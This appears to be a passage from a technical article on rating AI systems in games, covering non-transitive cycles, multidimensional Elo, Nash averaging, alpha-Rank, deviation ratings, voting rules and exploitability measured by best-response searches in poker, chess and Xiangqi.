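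The term "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because a matrix can have one without containing a cycle. In the earlier example of skill that is ordered but not additive, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. The cyclic part there is 111 points per pairing, but there is no cycle, since A beats both of the others. For a cycle to occur, the cyclic part has to be larger than the rating gap wherever a lower-rated system must win to complete the loop. In the table, C beats A because its 140-point bonus is larger than A's 80-point rating lead.

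### The disc game and multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game with no transitive part at all. Each player is a point on a disc, with two coordinates, and the payoff to player v against player w is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals v's distance from the center, times w's distance from the center, times the sine of the angle from v to w. Each player therefore beats everyone up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone up to half a turn clockwise. If the players are spread evenly over the disc, each one's wins and losses cancel out, so they all have the same average result.

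Three players spaced a third of a turn apart around a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Moving them towards the center makes their contests closer. If the payoff is the natural logarithm of the odds, three players at a distance of 0.99 from the center reproduce the cycle in which each system beats the next 70% of the time.

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, adds a disc game to ordinary ratings. Besides a rating r, each system has disc coordinates x and y, and the log-odds that i beats j are

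rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

If one disc can't capture the pattern, mElo can add more, at a cost of two extra numbers per system for each disc.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried the simplest version on results from eight Go programs, seven of them variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the programs form a cycle: an AlphaGo variant with a value network (which estimates who is winning), one with a policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen.

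| Pairing | Elo | mElo | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 41% | 72% | 70% |
| Policy variant beats Zen | 67% | 98% | 100% |
| Zen beats value variant | 42% | 55% | 60% |

Elo gets the favorite wrong in two of the three pairings, and mElo gets all three right. The cycle among these strong programs is real, but it's weaker evidence that mElo forecasts well, because eight programs have only 28 pairings and a model with three numbers per program ought to fit them well.

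Predicting hidden results is a harder test, and the extra terms can make the predictions worse. When Bertrand and colleagues simulated a game that followed Elo exactly, Elo predicted the hidden win rates almost perfectly, while mElo's typical error was about 5 percentage points. In a simulated disc game, however, Elo's typical error was 28 points and mElo's was 7. Their own method uses only disc games, without a separate rating. On matrices from a range of games, it did better on average than mElo while using fewer numbers per player. When the matrix was pure noise, adding more numbers per player made the predictions worse.

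They also show that any such payoff matrix is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) adds that, apart from contrived exceptions, this kind of description works only if one player's gain is the other's loss. The description therefore doesn't cover negotiations in which both sides can profit.

The disc also shows how an evaluator can miss a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if a rubber band stretched around all the players would enclose the center of the disc, a single loop runs through every player. If the center is outside the band, the players have a strict ranking. With rock, paper and scissors, the center is inside. Without scissors, rock looks like a worse player than paper. Balduzzi and colleagues warned in the 2019 paper that a system that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members aren't in the pool. An evaluator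 can therefore show that a particular pool is transitive, but not that the whole game is.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Cycles may be most common at middling levels of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many games have the shape of an upright spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of about that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

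Intuitively, there are many ways to be fairly good at a game. One chess player may attack well and defend badly while another does the opposite, so the winner can depend on how their habits interact. Players who are close to perfect have few weaknesses for a rival to target. The worst possible players lose to almost everyone, which leaves little room for cycles among them.

Czarnecki and colleagues support the wide middle with a proof. In a long game, players can send each other information through their moves before the result is decided. A Go program could encode a number in its early moves, read the number its opponent encoded, and then either play to win or lose on purpose, according to a table agreed in advance. With enough moves for the code, such programs can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that Go contains a cycle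 of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

That number is very weak evidence about ordinary Go programs, which don't lose on purpose when they recognize a code. More relevant evidence comes from nine games, for each of which the researchers assembled about 1,000 agents. Many were standard search algorithms that looked ahead by different amounts. The StarCraft II agents were versions of DeepMind's AlphaStar from different stages of its training.

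They measured the width of the top with a procedure called Nash clustering. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole payoff matrix, puts every agent that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster, then removes those agents and repeats the process on the rest. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster by itself, while the three systems with the 70% cycle would form a cluster of three. Large clusters therefore indicate a lot of cycling at that level of strength. The clusters were generally largest at middling strength, though the troop-dividing game Blotto and the disc game were exceptions.

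Cycles can still matter when a system is very strong. The hypothesis predicts narrowing as play approaches perfection, but the best system in the world may still be far from perfect. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to opponents that ordinary amateurs can beat, as a later section describes.

### The same test on human chess players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning-top pattern in human games. They argued that search algorithms may be a poor guide to how people play, because a chess engine with reduced search depth doesn't make the same mistakes as a weak human.

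The researchers collected more than a billion game records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server but analyzed far fewer. They drew 120,000 Lichess games per month, or 1.44 million per year, to give every month equal weight. They grouped players into narrow bins by rating and treated each bin as one strategy. For each pair of bins, they averaged the results, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, giving equal weight to games with each color. A bin counted as beating another if its average result against that bin was above zero.

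Sanjaya and colleagues applied Nash clustering to the resulting matrix and also counted the loops of three that passed through each bin. Both measures peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, on both websites and in every year they examined. Most players' ratings fall in the same range. They suggest that so many people may get stuck there because they have to learn to handle many different counter-strategies before moving up.

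The pattern is impressively consistent, but the method could produce some of it without any real cycles. Neighboring bins differ little in rating, and confirming a 10-point gap takes about 4,600 games. With fewer games, luck will often decide which bin appears to beat the other, creating false cycles. Where two bins had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts, which is transitive by design. These missing matchups are likely to be most common among very weak and very strong players, so the ends of the spinning top may look narrow partly because data are scarce there.

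Each rating bin also contains both attackers and defenders, so cycles between styles of play would mostly average out within it. Bertrand and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing individual players who had met many times, and the main pattern they found in chess was transitive. Their players were rated at least 2200, well above the range where Sanjaya and colleagues found the most cycling, so the two results are compatible. Neither result shows that chess players rated 1500 really form cycles.

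### How much cycling there is among language models

If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, language models should be prone to cycles in games they play only moderately well. The best reason to doubt that these cycles matter much in practice comes from He and colleagues, who checked whether the models' results depended on which opponents they faced.

One study fitted a single set of Elo ratings to 18 competitive games, with about 3,700 pairwise comparisons per model. It sorted each model's opponents into those more than 30 points stronger, those within 30 points, and those more than 30 points weaker. Some of these groups were empty, which left 25 combinations of model and group. In 21 of the 25, the actual win rate was within two percentage points of Elo's prediction. Refitting each model's rating separately against the top, middle and bottom of the leaderboard changed it by only 8 points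 on average. The study concluded that a model's rating depends little on which opponents it faces.

However, the check couldn't have detected a cycle among equally rated systems. The three systems that beat one another 70% of the time all have the same rating, so both of A's opponents fall into the "within 30 points" group. A wins 70% of its games against one and 30% against the other, which averages to the 50% that Elo predicts. The same is true of B and C. All three would pass with no measured error, even though Elo is wrong by 20 percentage points in every pairing.

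Part of the agreement between Elo's predictions and the results is also automatic, because a Bradley-Terry fit always comes close to reproducing a system's total wins. GPT-5-mini was rated more than 30 points above every other model, so all its matches fall into one group, and it won 68% of them, as Elo predicted. Pooling the 18 games hides further disagreement, because a model that does better than predicted against a rival in one game and worse in another can look close to the prediction overall.

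The largest errors appear in two groups that, judging by the ratings, each contained only one opponent, so there was no averaging across opponents. GPT-4o won 38% against the stronger group when Elo predicted 42%, and Gemma3-4B won 51% against the weaker group when Elo predicted 55%. With 405 and 514 comparisons, errors of four points could still be luck, and two other groups that each seem to contain a single opponent came within a point of the prediction. The check is good evidence that Elo handles differences in strength correctly on average, but not much evidence about individual matchups.

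A better check would compare predicted and actual win rates for each pairing in each game. He and colleagues had too few matches for that, since two models met only six times in each two-player game. With six matches, the standard error of a win rate is about 20 percentage points, as large as the effect in the 70% cycle. An evaluator needs about 47 matches per pairing to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% win rate from an even one.

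The Werewolf and poker tournaments on the Game Arena platform had far more data for each game. Werewolf showed no cycles. In poker, GPT-5 mini's winning record against Gemini 3 Pro Preview is more suggestive of a cycle. But it is only an upset unless Gemini 3 Pro Preview also beats some model that beats GPT-5 mini.

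## Deciding which opponents should count

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, so that every system wins half its games overall. Then B's developer enters a second copy of B, called B2, which plays exactly like the first and splits its games with it evenly:

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against B2 | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
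| A | – | 70% | 70% | 30% | 57% |
| B | 30% | – | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| B2 | 30% | 50% | – | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 30% | – | 43% |

A now leads and C is last, although none of the systems plays differently, because A has gained a second opponent that it usually beats and C has gained a second opponent that it usually loses to. Elo ratings fitted to an even round-robin have the same problem. They put A 70 points above C and predict that A wins 60% of their games, but A wins only 30%. With enough copies of B, A's average would approach 70% and C's would approach 30%.

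A clone is an entrant that performs the same, or nearly the same, as another entrant. Clones can appear without cheating, since a company may enter successive versions of one model, or the same model with different settings. Balduzzi and colleagues also worried about training methods that use Elo ratings to decide which agents to develop further, because an agent's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats.

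Clones can distort ratings even without a cycle. In an earlier example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%, but the best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues report in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) that with ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%. Clones leave the ratings unchanged only when win rates are perfectly additive, because the same ratings then fit every pairing.

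An evaluation method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of an entrant gives the copy the same score as the original and changes no other score. With such a method, organisers could accept every entrant without deciding which ones are too alike.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a clone-invariant method called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two players each choose one system to send into a match. The payoff is the rating gap implied by the win rate, so sending A against B is worth +147 points and sending it against C is worth −147.

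The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a set of weights p that no system beats on average. If Gᵢⱼ is the gap between systems i and j, this means that

sᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · Gᵢⱼ

is zero or less for every system i. There may be several such sets of weights. Nash averaging uses the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads the weight most evenly, and there is always exactly one of these. The sum sᵢ is then the system's score. Instead of averaging over everyone who happened to enter, the method averages over the opponents that a careful player would actually send.

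In the original example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each. Once B2 enters, B and its copy B2 share a third. Any split of that third is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives weights of 1/3 to A, 1/6 to B, 1/6 to B2 and 1/3 to C. A then scores 147/6 + 147/6 − 147/3, which is zero. The other three also score zero, so all four tie. If there were a hundred copies of B, each would get a weight of 1/300, and all the systems would still tie.

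When skill is perfectly additive, the top-rated system takes all the weight, and every other system's score is its distance from the top. Cycles, even lopsided ones, produce ties. In the earlier example, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 67% and C beats A 59%, the weights are 29% for A, 14% for B and 57% for C. All three score zero, even though A's average win rate is 60.5%, against 46% for C and 43.5% for B. The tie means only that a player facing the equilibrium mixture would have no reason to prefer one system to another.

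The method can also be unstable. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in 70% of games, but C beats A in only 51%. The three systems form a cycle, so they tie. If C wins 49% of its games against A instead, A beats both of the others and takes all the weight, and B drops from joint first to 147 points behind A, even though B's own results haven't changed. It would take thousands of games to tell 51% from 49%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump like this. They can guarantee only that the mixture is still almost unbeatable if the measured win rates are slightly wrong.

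They also tried the method on tasks, treating each task as an opponent. They used data from 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, with each game's scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. One player chose agents, and the other chose the games hardest for them. Human players came out level with the best programs, and they concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans. The programs had appeared to be ahead because the collection contained too many games that suited them. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark in 2020.

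### Letting systems take over a population

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the Nash equilibrium with a simulation of evolution that can handle games with more than two players and players in different roles.

In the simplest version, every member of a population plays the same system. Occasionally one member switches to another system at random. The new system will probably spread to everyone if it does better than the current one, and die out if it does worse. A system's score is the share of time, in the long run, that everyone plays it. The number α sets how strongly evolution favours the better system. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) explains that, in practice, researchers look for the largest α at which the computer's limited precision still leaves a route from every system to every other.

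α-Rank produces a unique ranking in time that grows polynomially with the number of strategy combinations, whereas no fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games. It also filters out systems that never last long in the population.

However, it fails the clone test. With A, B and C, a large α gives each system a third of the time. Adding B2, a clone of B, puts A first with 40% and leaves the other three with 20% each, just as adding it put A first under average win rates. This happens because two of the three possible newcomers can now replace C, while only C can replace A. A large α also largely ignores margins, since a system that wins 51% of its games replaces its rival almost as surely as one that wins 99%.

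### Games with more than two players

A game with more than two players, or with payoffs that don't cancel out, may have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, and it isn't clear which one an evaluator should use.

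*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of these difficulties by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a strategy for every player from a distribution that they all know, and the distribution is in equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one strategy of its own. These equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and exactly one of them spreads probability most evenly. A strategy's rating is its average payoff when the mediator recommends it.

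A strategy that the mediator never recommends has no rating. The researchers therefore suggest loosening the equilibrium slightly so that every strategy gets some weight. Loosening it further gradually makes the weights more equal, so an evaluator can choose a point between the equilibrium and a plain average over all opponents.

Their football example uses the 2018/19 Premier League season, in which Liverpool came out ahead of every club except Manchester City. Manchester City only broke even with several weaker clubs, including Chelsea, Leicester and Crystal Palace. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The method gives top ratings to the clubs in this loop, which puts Leicester and Crystal Palace, both mid-table sides, level with Manchester City. The researchers regard this as correct because all these clubs matter strategically. But Premier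 League clubs play each other only twice a season, so much of the loop could be luck, and a plain average over 38 matches is probably the better guide to which club is stronger.

With more than two players, choosing the most even equilibrium does not guarantee clone-invariance, because a copy changes what counts as even. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solve this by rating a strategy by how much a player would lose by ignoring the mediator and always playing it:

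r(a) = Σₛ σ(s) · [G(a, s₋) − G(s)]

Here s is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and σ(s) is the probability that the mediator recommends it. G(s) is the player's payoff if everyone complies, and G(a, s₋) is its payoff if it plays a while the others comply. In equilibrium no player gains by deviating, so no rating is above zero.

To find the ratings, a program looks for the equilibrium that players would be most reluctant to leave. It first minimizes the largest gain a player could get by deviating, then fixes the ratings of the strategies that prevent a further reduction, and repeats this for the remaining strategies. A clone has the same deviation payoffs as its original, so it adds no constraint and doesn't change any rating. The paper proves that deviation ratings always exist and are unique. In two-player zero-sum games, they equal Nash averages up to a constant.

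Marris and colleagues applied them to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a collection of 18 language-model tasks. They made the tasks into a third player, which earns more when the two models' scores are further apart. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each because it was strong at something different. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was good at summarising, and GPT-4o at a word puzzle called Connections. Someone choosing a model to summarise documents would learn little from the tie and would need the breakdown by task.

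They also tested whether the ratings help developers make progress. A program started with eight random strategies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Using deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium play in both a zero-sum game and a general-sum game, while using plain averages did so only in the zero-sum game.

### Treating results as votes

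Lanctot and colleagues take their methods from elections. They treat each task, or each game played, as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores from different tasks never have to be put on a common scale, which is a practical advantage over Nash averaging. On raw Atari scores, Nash averaging would put all its weight on a skiing game because every agent's score there is below −10,000.

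The voting rules have different guarantees:

| Voting rule | Always picks an agent that beats every other head to head | Clones can't change the ranking | If two groups of voters pick the same winner, so do both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

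Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which are closely related to Nash averaging. For each pair of agents, the payoff is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and each agent's equilibrium weight is its probability of winning. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the process on the remaining agents. Clones share a probability of winning, so in the example with B2, A and C each win with probability 1/3 and each copy of B with probability 1/6. The lower figure doesn't mean that B has become worse than A.

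Votes discard margins, so an agent that barely wins a task gets the same credit as one that doubles its rival's score. Votes also don't protect against copies of tasks, since adding similar tasks adds votes. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets evaluators give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues disagree. They have in mind public leaderboards where anyone can submit prompts, so the number of prompts of each kind reflects who submitted them more than what matters. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether someone chose the tasks deliberately.

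Some voting rules predicted results better than Elo in a test on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. The data covered 31,049 games among 52,958 people. A complete payoff table for that many players would have more than 10³² entries, which rules out Nash averaging. The researchers ranked the players using about 28,000 of the games, then used the ranking to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000. Copeland's rule, which compares agents by their head-to-head records, made the fewest errors, and two versions of approval voting also beat Elo by a clear margin. Borda, which gives points for each place in the ranking, did worse than Elo. The test included none of the clone-proof rules, so it doesn't show whether protection against clones improves or harms predictions.

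### Rating a model role by role

A model's win rate in Werewolf depends partly on which roles it gets. A method that Liu and colleagues designed for chatbot leaderboards can rate the model's play in each role separately.

Their game has three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. A judge compares the answers, and the king's payoff runs from −1 if the rebel's answer is much better to +1 if the king's is. The rebel's payoff is the opposite, except that it is −1 whenever both choose the same model. The prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference in quality, whichever answer is better, so it looks for prompts that one model answers much better than the other, while the opponent in the Atari example looked for the hardest games.

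A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always chose that model instead of following the equilibrium. Since the game has many equilibria, the method needs a rule for choosing one, and simply choosing the most even one would again let clones affect the ratings. For example, the most even mixture of two options is half and half, but if one of them appears ten times, the most even mixture gives that option 10/11 of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore measure evenness with what they call affinity entropy, which counts options with identical payoffs as one.

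They tested the method with 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen because Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on them. The model's Elo rank had fallen a long way after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the new ratings throughout. This is good evidence that the method resists copies, but much weaker evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro and may have preferred its own answers. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that are similar but not identical, although the rankings got worse only gradually with such prompts.

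The rating can be split into parts. With roles in place of prompts, it becomes a sum over the roles r:

rating(m) = Σᵣ x(r) · [W(m, r) − W(mix, r)]

Here x(r) is the equilibrium weight of role r, W(m, r) is model m's result in that role, and W(mix, r) is the result of the equilibrium mixture of models in the same role. Suppose the seer role has a weight of 60% and the werewolf role 40%. A model that wins 5 percentage points less often than the mixture as the seer and 2 points more often as a werewolf gets −3 from the first role and +0.8 from the second, for a rating of −2.2. An easy role gives no model an advantage, because the mixture wins it easily too.

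Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a game-theoretic rating of this kind for Werewolf. The weights still depend on the models in the pool. If they all played the doctor equally well, the doctor role would get little or no weight, even if a user cared about it more than any other.

A small example in Google DeepMind's *polarix*, a software library based on this work, has three tasks, three specialists that are each best at one of them, and a generalist that is best at none. The generalist gets the highest rating, but the specialists keep a good deal of weight in the equilibrium because the generalist doesn't beat all of them on every task.

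### What equilibrium weights leave out

Clone-invariance stops copies of a system from changing the ratings, but a new system can still change them sharply. Suppose A, B and C have equal ratings, and then D joins and beats A and B in 51% of games and C in 90%. Because D has a winning record against all three, Nash averaging gives it all the weight. A and B are now 7 points behind D, and C is 382 points behind, although the results among A, B and C haven't changed.

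Lanctot and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. With eight programs on 54 Atari games, Nash averaging produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human and a program that acted at random, the human joined the tie and one of the four programs dropped out. The set of games that received weight also changed almost completely, with only Breakout in both sets.

Defenders of equilibrium weights can fairly reply that a plain average also depends on the entrants, and that even weak entrants can distort it. Suppose D is a weak player that loses 90% of its games against B and C but beats A 60% of the time. In a round-robin, A's average falls to 47%, while B and C rise to 63%. Under Nash averaging, D gets no weight, and A, B and C remain tied.

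The drawback of that reply is that A's score no longer reflects its weakness against D. If D is cheap and widely used, anyone thinking of deploying A would want to know about that weakness.

Equilibria often give no weight to most of the available evidence. In the test with eight Atari programs, only four of the 54 games had any weight. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, Nash averaging used only two. GPT-4 came first on seven of the eight tasks, but the other task got 86.5% of the weight, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Few readers would accept that as a summary of the results. Scores based on two tasks are also more exposed to chance errors than scores based on eight.

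Newer methods partly address this problem by rewarding the task player for choosing tasks that separate models. A task that every strong model fails no longer gains weight just because it is hard. But the weights can still be concentrated on a few tasks, and Liu and colleagues found that a small subset of prompts largely determined their ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to want different weights. Newer methods give some of that control back by letting the user choose the players' payoffs. But this control is indirect, because few people could predict what weights a given set of payoffs will produce.

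### Stating the expected opponents

An evaluator can also state which opponents the system is likely to meet and weight the results accordingly. Suppose that 60% of opponents are expected to play like B, 20% like A and 20% like C. A then scores 58%, B 50% and C 42%. Adding copies of B doesn't change these scores, because the weights belong to kinds of opponent instead of individual entrants, and the copies share B's 60%. The evaluator has to judge which entrants are of the same kind, but the score predicts how well the system will do against the opponents it is expected to meet, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can propose others.

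This works well if the opponents don't choose their approach in response to the system, as when a game server assigns them at random, but badly if they adapt. If a company deploys A because of its 58% win rate, its rivals may switch to C, which would reduce A's win rate to 30%. Equilibrium weights are a better guess when both sides keep adjusting and neither can see what the other will do next. If an opponent can study A before choosing, neither kind of average is enough, and the evaluator needs A's worst-case result.

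When it isn't clear how opponents will behave, it helps to calculate the ranking both with a plain average over opponents and with equilibrium weights. Marris and colleagues did this with the football data, moving the weights gradually from the first to the second. Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle all rose as the weights approached equilibrium, so their positions depend heavily on an assumption about opponents. Anyone can run the same check on a set of AI systems if the organisers publish the full payoff matrix along with the ratings.

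## Exploitability: strength against the worst opponent

Exploitability is the standard measure of how badly a system could lose to an opponent who studies it first and aims at its weak spots. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a system X is

exploitability(X) = v − minₒ R(X, o)

Here v is the value of the game, R(X, o) is X's average result against opponent o, and the minimum is taken over every possible way of playing, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The opponent that gives X its lowest average result is the best response to X. Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy guarantees more than v, and it is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

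In the earlier game with two servers, an attacker succeeds one time in three when both sides play perfectly. A defender who always watches the main server loses half the time to an attacker who attacks the backup, so their exploitability is 17 percentage points. A defender who always watches the backup loses every time to an attack on the main server, so their exploitability is 67 points.

A related measure, NashConv, covers all the players at once. It adds up what each player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

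NashConv(s) = Σᵢ [maxₐ Gᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − Gᵢ(s)]

Here s is the set of strategies in use, Gᵢ(s) is player i's payoff, and Gᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) is its payoff if it switches to a. Suppose the attacker always attacks the main server and the defender always watches the backup. The attacker already succeeds every time, so it can't gain by switching. The defender could cut the success rate from 100% to zero by watching the main server, so NashConv is 100 points. The two players' exploitabilities, 33 points for the attacker and 67 for the defender, add up to the same total. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows that NashConv equals the sum of the exploitabilities in every two-player zero-sum game, so researchers can compute that sum without first working out the value of the game.

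Some papers, including *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. With three or more players, a low value is less reassuring because it means only that no player gains much by changing strategy alone. Two opponents who both change strategy can still make a third player do much worse.

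### Safe within the pool

In the earlier 70% cycle of A, B and C, always playing A has an exploitability of 20 points, while an even mixture of the three has an exploitability of zero. If both players always play A, each could gain 20 points by switching to C, so NashConv is 40 points.

Now suppose someone builds a fourth system, D, which beats each of the other three in 80% of games. The even mixture wins 20% of its games against D, so its exploitability rises from zero to 30 points. Always playing A also has an exploitability of 30 points, since D has replaced C as the best response. More games among A, B and C would not have revealed the mixture's weakness, because they contain no information about D.

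In the larger pool, the equilibrium is to play D every time, and D looks unexploitable until someone builds a system that beats it. An exploitability figure calculated from a payoff matrix therefore covers only opponents in that pool. Finding the full figure requires searching for opponents outside it.

### Computing it exactly, and guessing in poker

In a small game, a program can compute the best response exactly. It holds the tested strategy fixed, works backwards from the end of the game, and at each decision picks the action with the highest average payoff. In poker it also has to track how likely the tested player is to hold each hand, given the bets so far. Timbers and colleagues report that the calculation takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. It is barely feasible in two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible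 in no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰, or in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

For no-limit hold'em, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that takes little computation, called local best response (LBR). LBR needs access to the tested program's strategy. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's bets, it calculates how often the program would have made that bet with each hand and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again.

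Suppose that the pot holds 10 chips, calling costs 4, and LBR estimates a 40% chance of having the better hand. Calling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4, or 1.6 chips, which is better than folding for zero. LBR also considers raising by 10. If the program would fold half its hands to the raise, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 25% of the time, raising is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 14) = 2.25 chips

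so LBR raises. These are all legal poker moves, so the true best response must win at least as much as LBR does. The winnings are a lower bound on how much the program can lose.

Lisý and Bowling tried LBR on two University of Alberta programs called Hyperborean and on Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top three programs in that competition were very close, with margins below 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands in all their matches. The table gives LBR's winnings, also in big blinds per 100 hands, under different restrictions on when and how much it could bet:

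| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes from the first round | Pot-size and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 62 | 404 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 57 | 385 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 76 | 402 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 243 | 260 | 330 |

A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands. In LBR's best results, all four programs lost more than 318, over four times as much, even after allowing for luck. The main cause was that the programs treat similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve, and LBR doesn't.

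LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a head-to-head winner can be more exploitable than the program it beat. LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so a better search might find a larger weakness in Act1.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

LBR depends on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method for any two-player zero-sum game, so they trained the opponent instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary learning problem in an environment that doesn't change. Their learner combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it used the tested program's own strategy to predict that program's replies.

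In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, which are both small enough to solve exactly, the neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of the exact NashConv. It was also compared with LBR in a simplified no-limit hold'em, against players so crude that the most an opponent can win is known. The trained opponent found 69% of the available winnings against a player that always calls and 99% against one that acts at random, while LBR found 99% and 65%. Each method missed about a third of the available winnings against one of these players, so an evaluator should try several searches and keep the best result.

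Playing the tested system against a near-perfect opponent is no substitute for these searches. Timbers and colleagues trained a weak Leduc player that was slightly more exploitable than random play. A nearly unexploitable program beat it but won only 30% as much as a best response would have. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes the general reason: equilibrium play protects a player but forgoes extra gains against a flawed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

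Exploitability also has a drawback in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw.

### When the search finds nothing

Although a successful search proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. The same sources contain several clear examples of searches that failed for this reason.

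LBR won 62 big blinds per 100 hands from Hyperborean 2013 when it could bet from the first round and 506 when it could bet only in later rounds. It won less when it could bet from the start because it bets too much too early. Lisý and Bowling also tested LBR against a program that didn't merge similar hands but considered only pot-size and all-in bets. When LBR was limited to the same bets, it lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands, although an exact calculation showed that a best response would win 9. When LBR could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240.

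Timbers and colleagues had a similar failure in chess. They trained a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, and a learner to beat it. The learner could beat an early version of the copy but no version from later in training. They didn't conclude that the later versions were safe, because a learner that starts from random play and loses every game has nothing to learn from. The AlphaZero copy couldn't beat the engine Stockfish above its level 5 setting, so an opponent could clearly beat it.

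Comparing the trained attacker with a copy of the tested system catches some failed searches. The copy is always available as an opponent, so a real best response can never do worse against the system than the copy does. *NashDreamer* (2026) flags every case in which its search does worse, and reports the strongest of ten trained attackers instead of their average.

The check raises doubts about a result in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report in *JiangJun* that an approximate best response won 8.41% of games against their program and 25.53% against a standard AlphaZero program. They take this as evidence that their program is closer to perfect play. But a copy of their program would score 50% against it, counting draws as half a win. Unless at least 83% of the games were draws, the approximate best response did worse than the copy would, and its low win rate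 mostly reflects its own weakness.

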